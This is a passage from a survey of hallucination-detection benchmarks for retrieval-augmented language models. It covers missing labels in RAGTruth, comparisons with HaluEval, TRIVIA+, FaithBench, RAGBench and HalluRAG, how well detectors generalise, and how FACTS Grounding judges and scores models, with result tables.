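Annotators can still label a response correctly despite such faults, by comparing it with the text that remains. But the faults make hallucinations more likely, because a model may fill in the missing steps. A contradictory passage also makes the correct label unclear, as with the bus timetable that gives two times for the last bus.

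The wrong label concerns the dates of the Industrial Revolution. An annotator marked the response as an evident conflict, but its "late 18th and early 20th century" means the same as the passage's "the late 1700s" to "the early 1900s". Wrongly marked responses seem to be much rarer than missed hallucinations, judging by how few responses lost their label in RAGTruth-Enhance.

Wood and Forbes cited these defects as their reason for setting the labels aside and judging their product's responses themselves. They reported that it produced no hallucinations in 37 cases where GPT-3.5 Turbo or GPT-4 had originally produced a conflict. They did not test cases of baseless information, which is more common than conflict, so the "100%" in their title applies only to conflicts. Anyone can check their three examples of defects against the dataset, but cannot tell from them how common such defects are.

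### How missing labels distort detector scores

Missing labels can reverse the ranking of two detectors. In an invented example, 50 of 100 responses contain hallucinations, but the annotators labelled only 30 of those 50. One detector flags 45 of the 50, including 27 of the labelled ones, and wrongly flags five other responses. A second detector, which has learned to imitate the annotators, flags the same 27 labelled responses, none of the 20 hallucinated responses they missed, and three that contain no hallucination.

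| Detector | Labels used | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thorough | Incomplete | 54% | 90% | 67.5% |
| Thorough | Complete | 90% | 90% | 90% |
| Imitative | Incomplete | 90% | 90% | 90% |
| Imitative | Complete | 90% | 54% | 67.5% |

Of the thorough detector's 23 apparent false alarms, 18 are real hallucinations that the annotators missed, so its low precision under the incomplete labels is mostly due to annotation errors.

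Yu and colleagues tested several detectors against the new labels. One was LettuceDetect, which was trained on the original labels in RAGTruth's training set. They adapted three others so that only the source text counted as evidence: Vectara's commercial detector, which scores how consistent a response is with the source text; MetaQA, which checks altered versions of a response; and SelfCheckGPT, which they ran with ten extra responses per item instead of three. They also gave GPT-4o mini, the model that RT4CHART uses, a single prompt asking for the hallucinated spans.

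| Detector | RAGTruth++: precision / recall | RAGTruth++: F1 | RAGTruth-Enhance: precision / recall | RAGTruth-Enhance: F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RT4CHART | 84.5% / 71.8% | 77.6% | 78.1% / 92.0% | 84.5% |
| GPT-4o mini, single prompt | 86.1% / 63.0% | 72.7% | – | – |
| Vectara | 100% / 26.9% | 42.4% | 89.4% / 60.8% | 72.4% |
| LettuceDetect | 92.1% / 23.3% | 37.1% | 90.7% / 54.5% | 68.1% |
| MetaQA | 94.1% / 21.6% | 35.2% | 85.3% / 10.2% | 18.2% |
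| SelfCheckGPT | 84.3% / 14.3% | 24.4% | 100% / 16.7% | 28.6% |

LettuceDetect behaves much like the imitative detector. More than 90% of its flags are correct under the new labels, but it misses nearly half of the hallucinated responses in RAGTruth-Enhance and three-quarters of those in RAGTruth++. Its span F1 is 41.9% on RAGTruth-Enhance and 23.5% on RAGTruth++, compared with 58.9% for its large version on the original labels. Yu and colleagues do not specify which version they used. Neither re-annotation covers the 15,090 training responses, so new detectors trained on RAGTruth will probably learn to miss the same kinds of hallucinations.

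RT4CHART's lead on RAGTruth-Enhance is hard to interpret because the same researchers built the detector and relabelled the data. They also used a language model to choose which responses to review, which could favour detectors that rely on such models. RAGTruth++ is a fairer test because another group made its labels, and RT4CHART leads there too. Yu and colleagues describe its F1 as 83% higher than the best competitor's, but that competitor is Vectara, and the single prompt to GPT-4o mini comes within five points of RT4CHART at judging whole responses. The prompt is much worse at locating the hallucinations, with a span F1 of 8.1% compared with RT4CHART's 40.4%.

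High F1 scores on RAGTruth-Enhance are also less impressive than they look, because about 59% of its responses are hallucinated. A detector that flagged every response would have an F1 of about 74%, and only RT4CHART scores higher than that.

### Which published comparisons are most affected

Missing labels matter most when comparing a detector trained on RAGTruth's annotations with one that was not. In the original experiment, the fine-tuned Llama-2-13B beat a prompted GPT-4-turbo by 15 points at the response level, mainly because GPT-4-turbo raised about 1,045 apparent false alarms and Llama about 229.

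The 676 newly found hallucinated responses could reverse that result. Suppose all of them count as hallucinated and the other labels stay the same. Even if all of Llama's false alarms were among the 676, it would still miss about 630 hallucinated responses, so its F1 could not exceed 76%. GPT-4-turbo's F1 could reach 89%. If each detector flagged the 676 no more often than other responses without a hallucination label, Llama would score about 65% and GPT-4-turbo about 74%. GPT-4-turbo would then be ahead, but no better than a detector that flags every response.

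The span scores of newer prompted models such as GPT-5 have the same weakness, because finding a hallucination that the annotators didn't mark lowers a model's precision. SOPO's training rewarded it for matching the original spans, so part of its lead over the prompted models could come from learning what the annotators tended to leave unmarked.

Correcting labels has changed model rankings elsewhere. After Seo and colleagues fixed the wrong labels and removed the ambiguous claims from their 14 datasets, MiniCheck, a small model trained for fact-checking, fell from second to fifth place among nine models, while OpenAI's larger o1 rose from third to second. Many comparisons still treat the original labels as correct. *Verify with Caution* (Godbole and Jia, 2025), a study of automatic fact-checkers on a collection that includes RAGTruth, explicitly assumes that the human labels are highly accurate.

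Missing hallucination labels can affect results for question answering and summaries more than those for data-to-text writing. About 64% of the data-to-text responses in the test set already had a hallucination label, which left less room for omissions than in question answering, where about 18% had one. CORTEX's results cover only question answering. Yamada and Arase tested their detector on question answering and summaries. They set its threshold for marking a hallucination using 1,000 responses with the original labels, which calibrates it to mark about as much as the annotators did.

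The hallucination rates of the six models that wrote the responses are probably too low as well. GPT-4's rate in question answering is especially uncertain, because annotators labelled fewer than 50 of its 989 answers as hallucinated, and finding another 50 would more than double the rate.

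## Other hallucination corpora and what they leave out

A detector's score on RAGTruth is more convincing if the detector also does well on data that other people collected and labelled. Five other corpora allow this comparison: HaluEval, TRIVIA+, FaithBench, RAGBench and HalluRAG. Most of them collected mistakes that models make in ordinary use, but HaluEval prompted a model to write false answers. People labelled the responses in some of the corpora, and a model labelled them in others.

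### Errors written on request

For *HaluEval*, Li, Cheng and colleagues (2023) had ChatGPT write 30,000 hallucinations, 10,000 each for question answering, dialogue and summaries. For question answering, they gave it a HotpotQA question, the relevant text and the correct answer, and asked for an answer that "sounds plausible but is factually incorrect". The prompt described several kinds of error, such as contradicting the text or misunderstanding the question. In one of its examples, the text identifies the Midland Trail as U.S. Highway 60, and the false answer is U.S. Highway 70.

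HaluEval uses ChatGPT to write two false answers to each question and pick the more plausible one. It pairs this answer with the original correct answer, so nobody has to label either of them. However, ChatGPT may write a true answer when asked for a false one.

In *Rethinking Evaluation for LLM Hallucination Detection*, which introduced TRIVIA+ in May 2026, Amazon researchers compared HaluEval with two corpora of natural errors. They fine-tuned Mistral-7B separately on each corpus. They also prompted Claude 3.5 Sonnet to act as a judge without training, and used it to run the consistency checker SelfCheckGPT.

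| | HaluEval (question answering) | RAGTruth (question answering) | TRIVIA+ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Origin of the errors | Written on request | Natural | Natural |
| Share of responses hallucinated | 50% | about 18% | about 35% |
| Flag every response, F1 | 66.7% | about 31% | about 52% |
| SelfCheckGPT, F1 | 86.9% | 34.6% | 67.5% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet as judge, F1 | 82.5% | 61.7% | 69.4% |
| Fine-tuned Mistral-7B, F1 | 99.6% | 67.1% | 66.3% |
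| Fine-tuned Mistral-7B, AUROC | 99.9% | 87.1% | 77.7% |

The fine-tuned detector is almost perfect on HaluEval but misses or wrongly flags many responses in RAGTruth and TRIVIA+. Part of the gap in F1 comes from the different shares of hallucinated responses, since flagging every response would score 66.7% on HaluEval. But AUROC, which does not depend on that share, is also lower on RAGTruth and TRIVIA+. It is lowest on TRIVIA+, so TRIVIA+ is harder for this detector than RAGTruth, even though the F1 scores on the two are nearly equal.

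HaluEval is probably easy to learn because its true answers are HotpotQA's short reference answers, while ChatGPT wrote the false ones and could make them about five words longer. A fine-tuned detector could learn to recognise ChatGPT's style without consulting the source text. In RAGTruth and TRIVIA+, the same models wrote both the grounded and the hallucinated responses, so style is a weaker clue to which responses are hallucinated.

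HaluEval was harder for the prompted models of 2023. ChatGPT classified only 62.6% of the question-answering items correctly, where guessing would give 50%. Li and colleagues found that ChatGPT did better when given the relevant knowledge, so this figure does not measure how well it could check an answer against a text.

### How TRIVIA+ was built

TRIVIA+ has 3,224 responses to questions from TriviaQA, Natural Questions, MS MARCO, DROP and CovidQA. The responses came from two open models, Gemma-7B and Mixtral 8x7B, and a commercial model from 2024 with more than 150 billion parameters. The Amazon researchers could not name the commercial model for legal reasons.

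They first gave the commercial model questions from all five datasets. They then compared each answer with the reference answer using ROUGE, a measure of word overlap that runs from 0 to 1, and kept only the questions whose answers scored below 0.1. An answer that shares almost no words with the reference is more likely to be wrong, so this gave the annotators more hallucinations to find. The other two models then answered the same questions from the same source texts.

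Eighteen annotators gave each sentence one of the four TRIVIA+ labels, and the strictest label in a response determined the verdict on the whole response. For example, a response about the Battle of Gettysburg fails because it adds "over 50,000 casualties", a figure missing from the source text. Annotators could look up general terms on the internet, but not facts about particular people, dates or events. So if an article mentions only "Docter", a response that calls him Pixar's chief creative officer gets "not mentioned".

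Two annotators labelled each response in the first third of the data. If they disagreed, two more labelled it, and if fewer than three of the four then agreed, another two labelled it as well. The researchers then used a statistical model to estimate each annotator's reliability and dropped several of the least reliable. Three of the remaining annotators labelled each response in the rest of the data.

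After training, individual TRIVIA+ annotators were right about 77% of the time, and pairs who agreed were right 89% of the time. If such annotators chose between two labels and made independent errors, a majority of three would be right about 87% of the time. Dropping the weakest annotators should have raised that figure, but some of the final labels are probably still wrong. Agreement between three annotators was 0.46 on a version of kappa for more than two people, while RAGTruth's agreement rate implies a kappa of about 0.83. The longer source texts in TRIVIA+ may explain part of the difference.

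### What selection does to the hallucination rate

The 35% hallucination rate in TRIVIA+ describes the selected answers and doesn't estimate how often its three models hallucinate. Suppose a model writes 1,000 answers, of which 100 contain a hallucination. If 60 of those 100 share almost no words with the reference answer, and so do 110 of the 900 grounded answers, the selection keeps those 170 answers. About 35% of them contain a hallucination, although the model's rate across all its answers was 10%. *Rethinking Evaluation for LLM Hallucination Detection* gives no figure for unselected answers, so the three models' rate before selection is unknown.

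Even among the selected responses, hallucinations were more common in those that overlapped less with the reference. The hallucination rate was 37% for ROUGE scores below 0.01 and 20% for scores between 0.01 and 0.1. Most of the selected responses were still grounded, since a correct answer can use different words from the reference.

The higher rate makes detectors look more precise than they would be in ordinary use. Claude 3.5 Sonnet had a precision of 60.1% and a recall of 82.1% on TRIVIA+, which implies that it wrongly flagged about 29% of the grounded responses. If it made errors at the same rates on data with 10% hallucinated responses, its precision would be about 24%.

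The selection of questions also complicates comparisons between the models. The commercial model hallucinated in 18.4% of its responses, against 41.2% for Gemma and 42.6% for Mixtral. The researchers chose questions on which the commercial model's answers looked doubtful, so its real advantage may be larger. This argument is weaker if they based the selection on every model's answers, as an appendix to the paper suggests.

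In TRIVIA+, half of the responses to DROP's numerical questions contained a hallucination, compared with 18.1% for MS MARCO and 14.4% for CovidQA. DROP supplies 42% of the corpus's responses and about 60% of the hallucinated ones, so scores depend heavily on how well a detector checks numbers.

A response that repeats most of the reference answer but changes one detail is unlikely to pass the selection, so TRIVIA+ may contain too few subtle errors. The researchers acknowledge this. They compared detectors on responses with more and less overlap and found that AUROC differed by at most five percentage points. But all the responses in that comparison had a ROUGE score below 0.1, so the comparison cannot show how detectors would do on the answers that the selection removed.

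HaluEval also includes a separate set of 5,000 ordinary ChatGPT responses labelled by people. ChatGPT answered each candidate request three times, and the set keeps the requests whose answers differed most. The later HaluEval 2.0 also favours dissimilar answers, and *HalluLens* (2025) warns that this may overstate how common hallucinations are in real use.

### FaithBench and disputed summaries

*FaithBench* (Bao, Li and colleagues, 2024) looked for difficult cases in another way. It applied five detectors to summaries by ten models, taken from a leaderboard run by the company Vectara, and kept passages for which the detectors disagreed on at least seven of the ten summaries. Removing passages with faults such as stray advertisements left 66 passages and 660 summaries.

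Eleven annotators, most of them specialists in hallucination detection, marked the suspect spans. A "benign" span is a clear hallucination that common sense, logic or world knowledge supports, so a reader might welcome it. A "questionable" span is one that some people would call a hallucination and others would not. All other hallucinations are "unwanted". Users can therefore decide how strict to be, and their decision changes the results:

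| Model | Unwanted only | Unwanted or questionable | All three |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 39.3% | 52.5% | 65.6% |
| GPT-3.5-Turbo | 44.3% | 54.1% | 62.3% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 49.2% | 62.3% | 83.6% |
| Mistral-7B | 68.9% | 78.7% | 85.2% |

Claude 3.5 Sonnet has the fourth-lowest rate of the ten models if only unwanted hallucinations count, but ties for seventh if benign ones count too. The gaps between the top models are small. The percentages are consistent with 61 summaries per model, although the dataset has 66, so GPT-4o leads GPT-3.5-Turbo by only three summaries in the first column.

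The annotators first worked alone, and their agreement was sometimes no better than chance. It rose considerably after they discussed their disagreements, but Krippendorff's alpha, a chance-corrected measure of agreement, was still only 0.58 when "questionable" counted as a separate level.

Detectors did badly on FaithBench, partly because of how Bao and colleagues chose the cases. If two detectors give opposite verdicts on every summary, exactly one is right each time, so their average accuracy must be 50%. FaithBench used five detectors and included some undisputed summaries, which weakens this effect, but it still lowers their scores. Results for detectors that played no part in the selection are more informative. The best of these, GPT-4-Turbo, had a balanced accuracy (the average of its accuracy on each class) of 57.7%, and the fact-checker MiniCheck reached 55.0%. Guessing gives 50%,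 so these cases are hard for other detectors too, though Bao and colleagues warn that their rankings may not hold for ordinary summaries.

### Labels written by models

Human labels are expensive, so some corpora use a model's labels instead. *RAGBench* (Friel, Belyi and Sanyal, 2024) uses GPT-4 to label about 100,000 responses to questions from 12 datasets. GPT-4 marked which sentences of each response the source text supported, and a response failed if any sentence was unsupported. It also marked which parts of the text were relevant to the question and which parts the response used, so RAGBench can test retrieval systems as well as the models that write the responses.

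Friel and colleagues found that GPT-4's verdicts matched human ones for 93% of responses in DelucionQA, a set of questions about a Jeep manual. But GPT-4 found hallucinations in only 1% to 20% of responses, depending on the dataset, so a labeller that called every response grounded would probably also agree with people most of the time.

They reported no such comparison for hallucination labels on the legal and financial datasets, where GPT-4 found hallucinations in only about 1% of responses. If GPT-4 mislabeled 7% of these responses, as it did on DelucionQA, the true rate could be several times higher, or most of the responses it flagged could be grounded. Even if its labels are correct, the 508 legal test items contain only about five hallucinated responses, too few for a useful test of detectors.

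In *The HalluRAG Dataset*, Ridder and Schilling (2024) used GPT-4o to label 19,731 sentences. GPT-4o made four true-or-false judgements about each sentence, such as whether it conflicted with the source passage, and fixed rules turned these into a label. GPT-4o agreed with people on all but six of 274 sentences, but the task was unusually easy. GPT-4o had written each question from a particular Wikipedia sentence, and it was given the passage and the correct answer when it labelled the responses.

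TRIVIA+ shows how model labels can distort results, because it includes four sets of deliberately faulty labels alongside the human ones. One set uses a model's labels, two imitate human error by restoring votes that other annotators had overruled, and the fourth flips labels at random. *Rethinking Evaluation for LLM Hallucination Detection* sets the error rate at 15% for each set.

When the Amazon researchers scored a prompted judge against the model's labels, its F1 was 92.9%, compared with 69.2% against the human labels. The judge's prompt was nearly the same as the labelling model's, so the two probably made many of the same mistakes. The fine-tuned detector's F1 rose only from 66.3% to 70.8%. Random errors instead lowered every detector's F1 by four to nine points.

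Faulty training labels had a smaller effect, lowering the fine-tuned detector's F1 from 66.3% to between 63.1% and 64.3%. The paper's introduction claims that realistic errors are more harmful than random ones, but its results show no clear difference.

These tests are a reason for caution about one of RAGBench's main findings. Friel and colleagues report that a fine-tuned model with only 400 million parameters outperformed prompted judges. GPT-4 produced the labels used to train and test the model, so part of the model's lead could come from learning GPT-4's labeling patterns.

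### Subjects, languages and models

The table compares what the five corpora and RAGTruth cover. The HaluEval row leaves out the 5,000 responses that people labelled, which answer general requests rather than questions about a source text.

| Corpus | Task | Subjects | Language | Models that wrote the responses | Labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RAGTruth | Question answering, business descriptions, summaries | Daily life, restaurants, news | English | GPT-3.5, GPT-4, Llama 2, Mistral-7B | Spans, by people |
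| HaluEval | Question answering, dialogue, summaries | Wikipedia topics, film, sport, news | English | ChatGPT | Whole responses, from the request to ChatGPT |
| TRIVIA+ | Question answering | General knowledge, web searches, COVID-19 research | English | Commercial model from 2024, Gemma-7B, Mixtral 8x7B | Sentences, by people |
| FaithBench | Summaries | Short passages from older datasets | English | Ten, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.1 | Spans, by people |
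| RAGBench | Question answering | Medicine, law, finance, customer support, general knowledge | English | Mostly GPT-3.5 and Claude 3 Haiku | Sentences, by GPT-4 |
| HalluRAG | Question answering | Recent additions to Wikipedia | English | Llama 2, Mistral-7B | Sentences, by GPT-4o |

None of the six corpora includes responses from a model released after 2024, although TRIVIA+ appeared in 2026. Researchers still test new detectors on the older corpora. For example, *Evidence-Aligned Entity Verification for Hallucination Detection in Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (September 2026) uses RAGTruth and two parts of RAGBench. GPT-3.5-turbo and GPT-4 wrote only about 11% of RAGTruth's hallucinated responses, so a detector trained on it learns mainly from the mistakes of small or early open models. Stronger models may make fewer and subtler mistakes, and a detector's precision falls when hallucinations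 become rarer.

All six corpora are in English. PsiloQA and Mu-SHROOM are multilingual and mark hallucinated spans, but *LEMON* notes that their models answered from parametric knowledge alone, so they test whether an answer is true, which a detector of ungrounded claims may not be able to judge. *HalluDial* (2024) cites two benchmarks for Chinese models, including UHGEval. NoMIRACL, which Ridder and Schilling considered using, is multilingual and uses retrieved passages, and it tests whether a model recognises that it cannot answer. If Furumai and colleagues are right that RAGTruth's detailed human labels are unique among public RAG datasets, no other language has an equivalent.

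Specialist documents have the weakest labels. RAGBench is the only one of the six corpora with legal contracts and company accounts, and its labels for them come from GPT-4 alone. TRIVIA+ has human labels for medical texts, but only 139 of its responses cover these.

HalluRAG gives the most attention to unanswerable questions. Ridder and Schilling wrote two prompts for each question, one with the passage that answers it and one with an unrelated passage. They used Wikipedia sentences whose sources were all dated after 22 February 2024, so the models could not have learned the answers in training. A model that answered without the right passage was therefore inventing or guessing.

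One study trained small classifiers to detect hallucinations from a model's internal state, meaning the numbers it computes while it writes. On Mistral-7B's responses, classifiers trained on one kind of question were about 70% accurate for answerable questions and almost perfect for unanswerable ones. Detecting hallucinations on the unanswerable questions mostly requires recognising whether the model declined to answer. It is also easier than many real cases, because a search often returns a passage that is on the right subject but lacks the answer. SQuAD 2.0's question about the unnamed whaling treaty is closer to those cases.

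### Detectors on unfamiliar data

A detector is more useful if it works on data unlike its training data. Dubanowska, Żelaszczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Representation-based Broad Hallucination Detectors Fail to Generalize Out of Distribution*, tested this for detectors that use a model's internal state. They trained or tuned detectors on RAGTruth and tested them on both RAGTruth and SQuAD, using Llama-2-7B:

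| Detector | AUROC on RAGTruth | AUROC on SQuAD |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 79.5% | 51.4% |
| SAPLMA | 74.9% | 55.2% |
| ReDeEP | 73.2% | 51.6% |
| Random forest | 69.9% | 50.3% |

On SQuAD, all four detectors were little better than guessing. They had probably learned features of RAGTruth instead of general signs of hallucination. Dubanowska and colleagues identified one such feature, which is that most data-to-text responses in RAGTruth contain a hallucination. A rule that flags every data-to-text response and nothing else therefore has an AUROC of 71.2%, almost as high as ReDeEP's. Within individual tasks, ReDeEP scored 63.6% on question answering, 57.7% on summaries and 39.5% on data-to-text writing. A detector can therefore get a fairly high pooled score on RAGTruth even if it mainly recognises the type of task.

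Ridder and Schilling had found much the same in 2024. Their classifiers were 60% to 75% accurate when trained and tested on HalluRAG. When trained on HalluRAG and tested on RAGTruth, or the reverse, they were 50% to 55% accurate for Llama-2-7B and 55% to 64% accurate for Mistral-7B.

*LEMON* reports a better result from October 2026. Its detector uses attention, how strongly a model draws on each earlier token as it writes the next one. The parts of a model that carry useful attention signals differ between models, so the detector is designed not to depend on their order. When trained on RAGTruth responses from five models and tested on a sixth, the better version of the detector averaged 69.4% AUROC, compared with 51.4% for a standard classifier on internal states.

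The detector then averaged 67.7% on PsiloQA and Mu-SHROOM responses from ten models it had not seen, so its score fell little on unfamiliar data. A simple measure based on token probabilities averaged 53.8%. But 67.7% is still modest, and each of the ten test sets had only 53 to 100 responses. Neither dataset gives the models a source text, so the result does not show that the detector would find ungrounded claims in an unfamiliar collection of documents.

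A detector that ranks responses well may still need a new threshold on different data. *Temporal Multi-Signal Fusion for Token-Level Hallucination Detection* reports that 53% of the tokens in the English part of PsiloQA are hallucinated, compared with 5.6% in RAGTruth, so a threshold that suits RAGTruth could flag far too few tokens in PsiloQA.

These studies mostly concern detectors that depend on a model's internal state, so they leave open how well a detector that reads only the source text and the response, such as SOPO, would transfer. *Rethinking Evaluation for LLM Hallucination Detection* lists training on one corpus and testing on another as future work. Prompted judges need no training data, and on TRIVIA+ one such judge, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, slightly outscored the detector the researchers had fine-tuned on that corpus.

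### Machine labels for newer models

*LEMON* extended RAGTruth with responses from Mistral-Nemo-12B, Qwen2.5-3B and Qwen2.5-7B to train and test its detector on output from more models. These models are newer than RAGTruth's original six, though still from 2024. A larger model, Qwen2.5-32B, marked the hallucinated spans using RAGTruth's prompt for detectors.

The researchers checked the first ten test responses from each model on each task, a total of 90 responses with 220 marked spans. Most marks were correct, and the errors were mainly false alarms. In one case, Qwen2.5-32B marked the statement that a restaurant was in Santa Barbara, even though the record listed that city. For about 1.7% of spans in the full test set, the model appears to have listed the span as a hallucination and then withdrawn it in its explanation, but the program that collected the labels ignored the withdrawal.

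The reviewers may have been lenient in places. They accepted "15-time Grammy winner" as a conflict with an article that lists 30 Grammy nominations for B.B. King. Both can be true, so under RAGTruth's definitions the claim is baseless information.

The team concluded that the labels were good enough for training, but they are not good enough to estimate how often the newer models hallucinate. Qwen2.5-32B marked at least one span as hallucinated in 28 of the 30 question-answering responses (93%). The original annotators did so in 29% of theirs, and in 52% of those from Llama-2-7B, the worst model on that task. Newer models are unlikely to be that much worse, so false alarms probably account for much of the difference. A length limit also cut off most of the new answers. Because the human labels in the extended dataset miss many hallucinations and the machine labels include too many, a comparison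 of its older and newer models would largely reflect the difference in labelling.

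## How FACTS Grounding tests and scores models

FACTS Grounding stores prompts instead of labelled responses, so it needs no new human labels to test models newer than those in RAGTruth and the other corpora.

### The prompts

FACTS Grounding has 1,719 prompts, 860 public and 859 private, produced by hired writers. Each prompt contains a system instruction to answer only from the supplied document, the document itself (a text or a set of reviews from the web), and a user request that the model can answer from the document, usually at some length.

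One public prompt includes a document comparing free-market, command and mixed economies, and the user asks "which famous economists are mentioned?" The system instruction requires headed sections, each with an explanation in exactly three bullet points, although a list of names would answer the question. If the document contains only one or two facts about an economist, a model may fill the remaining bullets with what it learned in training, and a single unsupported bullet is enough to fail the response.

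Google DeepMind's *FACTS Grounding* (2024), the post that launched the benchmark, gives the mix of subjects:

| Subject | Share of prompts |
|---|---|
| Medicine | 29.0% |
| Law | 22.3% |
| Internet and technology | 19.2% |
| Finance | 18.1% |
| Retail and products | 11.4% |

The most common tasks are fact-finding (31.6%) and finding and summarising material (29.7%). The rest include explaining a term, comparing concepts and listing pros and cons. All the public prompts are in English, according to Google DeepMind's *FACTS Grounding 1.0 Public Examples*.

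Jacovi and colleagues told the writers to avoid requests that need creative writing, expert knowledge, mathematics or complex reasoning. They also ruled out questions about a text's tone or its author's intentions. They checked every prompt by hand and discarded those that broke these rules, were trivial, or did not restrict the model to the document. PDF documents whose text was unreadable after text recognition were removed too.

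These exclusions keep the test focused on grounding by preventing weak algebra, for example, from causing a model to fail. They also remove many cases where people disagree about whether the document supports an answer, such as long calculations and guesses about what an author meant. But they limit what a good score shows about professional work. Just over half of the prompts concern medicine or law, yet none should require a doctor's or lawyer's training. A high score on the financial documents doesn't show that a model can calculate a profit margin from a company's accounts, a kind of task that DROP tests on a small scale.

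### From verdicts to a score

Each judge model gives two separate verdicts on a response, one on whether it is grounded and one on whether it addresses the request.

A judge model marks a response as grounded only if the evidence supports every claim that needs support. The evidence includes the user's request as well as the document, so a response can repeat what the user said without failing. Version 1 used Gemini 1.5 Pro, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet as judges. Jacovi and colleagues chose models from three companies because models tend to rate their own responses higher.

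The judges use two different prompts. Gemini 1.5 Pro and GPT-4o label each sentence as supported, unsupported, contradictory or not in need of evidence, and they must quote an excerpt that fully supports each sentence they accept. They may not use world knowledge "unless it is truly trivial", which is close to the strict rule about outside knowledge. By that standard, a judge might let a response place Lyon in France, but it should reject an unsupported remark about the city's rivers. Claude 3.5 Sonnet uses a simpler prompt, labelling each sentence accurate or inaccurate and failing the response if any sentence is inaccurate.

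To decide eligibility, the judge lists the instructions in the user's request, ranks them by importance and checks whether the response meets each one. It checks a second response the same way for comparison. It then reports no issues, minor issues or major issues. In version 1, a response was ineligible only if all three judges found major issues.

The eligibility judges receive the user's request but not the document, because Jacovi and colleagues found that judgments made without the document matched human labels better. The judges can therefore detect a vague answer, but not whether a detailed answer omits the document's most important point. They also don't receive the system instruction, so a response that ignored the three-bullet rule in the economics prompt could probably still count as eligible.

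The final score combines the verdicts. For response i and judge j, let g_ij be 1 if the judge finds the response grounded and 0 if not. Let d_i be 1 if the response is disqualified and 0 if not. The score from judge j on split s, which has N_s prompts, is:

S_js = (1 / N_s) × Σ g_ij (1 − d_i), summed over the responses in the split

With J judges and two splits, the final score is the average of all these scores:

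F = (1 / 2J) × Σ S_js, summed over judges and splits

Suppose the kettle warranty were a public prompt and a model responded: "The warranty lasts 24 months, and the manufacturer will repair or replace a faulty kettle." The judges might disagree about it. The second claim is slightly too broad, because the warranty excludes limescale damage, and the response is also rather short. These verdicts are invented:

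| Judge | Does it address the request? | Is it grounded? | g |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | Minor issues | Yes | 1 |
| GPT-4o | Major issues | No | 0 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | No issues | Yes | 1 |

Only GPT-4o found major issues, so the response stays eligible and d is 0. Gemini 1.5 Pro and Claude 3.5 Sonnet considered it grounded, so it adds 1/860 to the public score from each of them and nothing to the one from GPT-4o. Its contribution to the final score is 2 / (6 × 860), or 0.039 percentage points, which is two-thirds of the maximum for one public response. A majority vote would have given it full credit. If all three judges had found major issues, d would be 1 and the response would add nothing, regardless of the grounding verdicts.

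Version 2 has only two judges. Cheng and colleagues write that it keeps version 1's evaluation approach, which suggests that both judges must find a response ineligible to disqualify it, but they do not state the rule. If both must agree, disqualification may be somewhat easier than before, since two judges are more likely than three to agree that a response is ineligible.

### Why vague answers lose their credit

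Jacovi and colleagues illustrate the need for the eligibility check with an example in which a model is given a report on renewable energy and asked for the key advantages and disadvantages of wind power. The one-sentence response calls wind energy renewable and clean and adds that it has "some challenges too". The report supports all of this, so a grounding judge should pass it. But the response omits specifics a reader would want, such as cost, suitable locations and the effect on wildlife. A more useful answer would include them, but each added claim could be unsupported and make the answer fail, so scoring on grounding alone would favour the vague response.

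Training a model only for factual accuracy can make its responses less complete. *From Refuse to Richness* (2026) compares several rewards for training models to write long factual responses, and uses FACTS Grounding prompts, among others, to monitor progress. When the reward for an 8-billion-parameter Llama model depended on factual accuracy alone, its grounding accuracy rose from 24% to 47% on one of two sets of measurements. But its responses shrank from an average of 21 claims to 15, and their coverage of the points a good answer should include fell from 23% to 14%. A smaller Qwen3 model also made fewer claims after the same training, though its coverage rose slightly.

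The eligibility check would probably not disqualify a model's responses just because they had become shorter. Jacovi and colleagues required all the judges to agree before disqualifying a response, so that the check would remove only the worst responses and the score would stay focused on grounding. A model that makes four safe points where another makes ten can therefore still gain an advantage.

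In version 1, the check had a small effect on scores. Jacovi and colleagues put the reduction at 1% to 5%, although their published averages fell by 0.4 to 2.9 points. Scores from individual judges fell by up to 6.4 points. The only change in ranking was that Gemini 2.0 Flash Experimental overtook Gemini 1.5 Flash for first place, and the two were within a point of each other before and after the check.

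### The first results, from December 2024

Jacovi and colleagues tested nine models from Google, Anthropic and OpenAI for the launch. In this table, the scores for the public and private prompts are averages over the three judges after disqualification:

| Model | Before disqualification | Final score | Public prompts | Private prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.0 Flash Experimental | 85.6% | 83.6% | 82.9% | 84.3% |
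| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 85.8% | 82.9% | 83.3% | 82.5% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 82.7% | 80.0% | 80.9% | 79.2% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 82.2% | 79.4% | 81.9% | 76.9% |
| GPT-4o | 79.8% | 78.8% | 78.2% | 79.4% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 75.3% | 74.2% | 77.5% | 70.9% |
| GPT-4o mini | 72.2% | 71.0% | 70.3% | 71.7% |
| o1-mini | 62.5% | 62.0% | 60.9% | 63.1% |
| o1-preview | 62.1% | 61.7% | 61.1% | 62.2% |

The 95% confidence intervals on the final scores are about two points either way, so the order of the top two models could be due to chance, as could the order of the next three. Jacovi and colleagues also combined the six rankings from the individual judges and splits, which gave the same order as the averages.

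OpenAI's first models trained to reason at length before answering, o1-preview and o1-mini, scored lowest. Their responses usually addressed the request, so disqualification lowered their scores the least, but they included something that a judge considered unsupported more often than other models' responses did.

### Version 2 and later scores

In December 2025, Cheng and colleagues replaced the judges with Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-5 and slightly changed the prompt for grounding verdicts. They kept the same 1,719 prompts for the models under test. The new judges and prompt agreed better with human labels on a fresh set of responses. Fifteen models received these scores:

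| Model | Score | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 74.2% | ±2.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 69.9% | ±2.1 |
| GPT-5 | 69.6% | ±2.1 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 69.0% | ±2.1 |
| Claude 4.5 Opus | 62.1% | ±3.3 |
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet Thinking | 61.8% | ±2.3 |
| GPT-5 mini | 58.3% | ±2.3 |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 56.1% | ±2.3 |
| Claude 4.1 Opus | 54.8% | ±2.4 |
| Grok 4 | 54.7% | ±2.3 |
| GPT-5.1 | 50.0% | ±2.3 |
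| GPT-4.1 | 45.6% | ±2.3 |
| Grok 4 Fast | 43.1% | ±2.3 |
| o3 | 36.2% | ±2.2 |
| o4-mini | 29.3% | ±3.0 |

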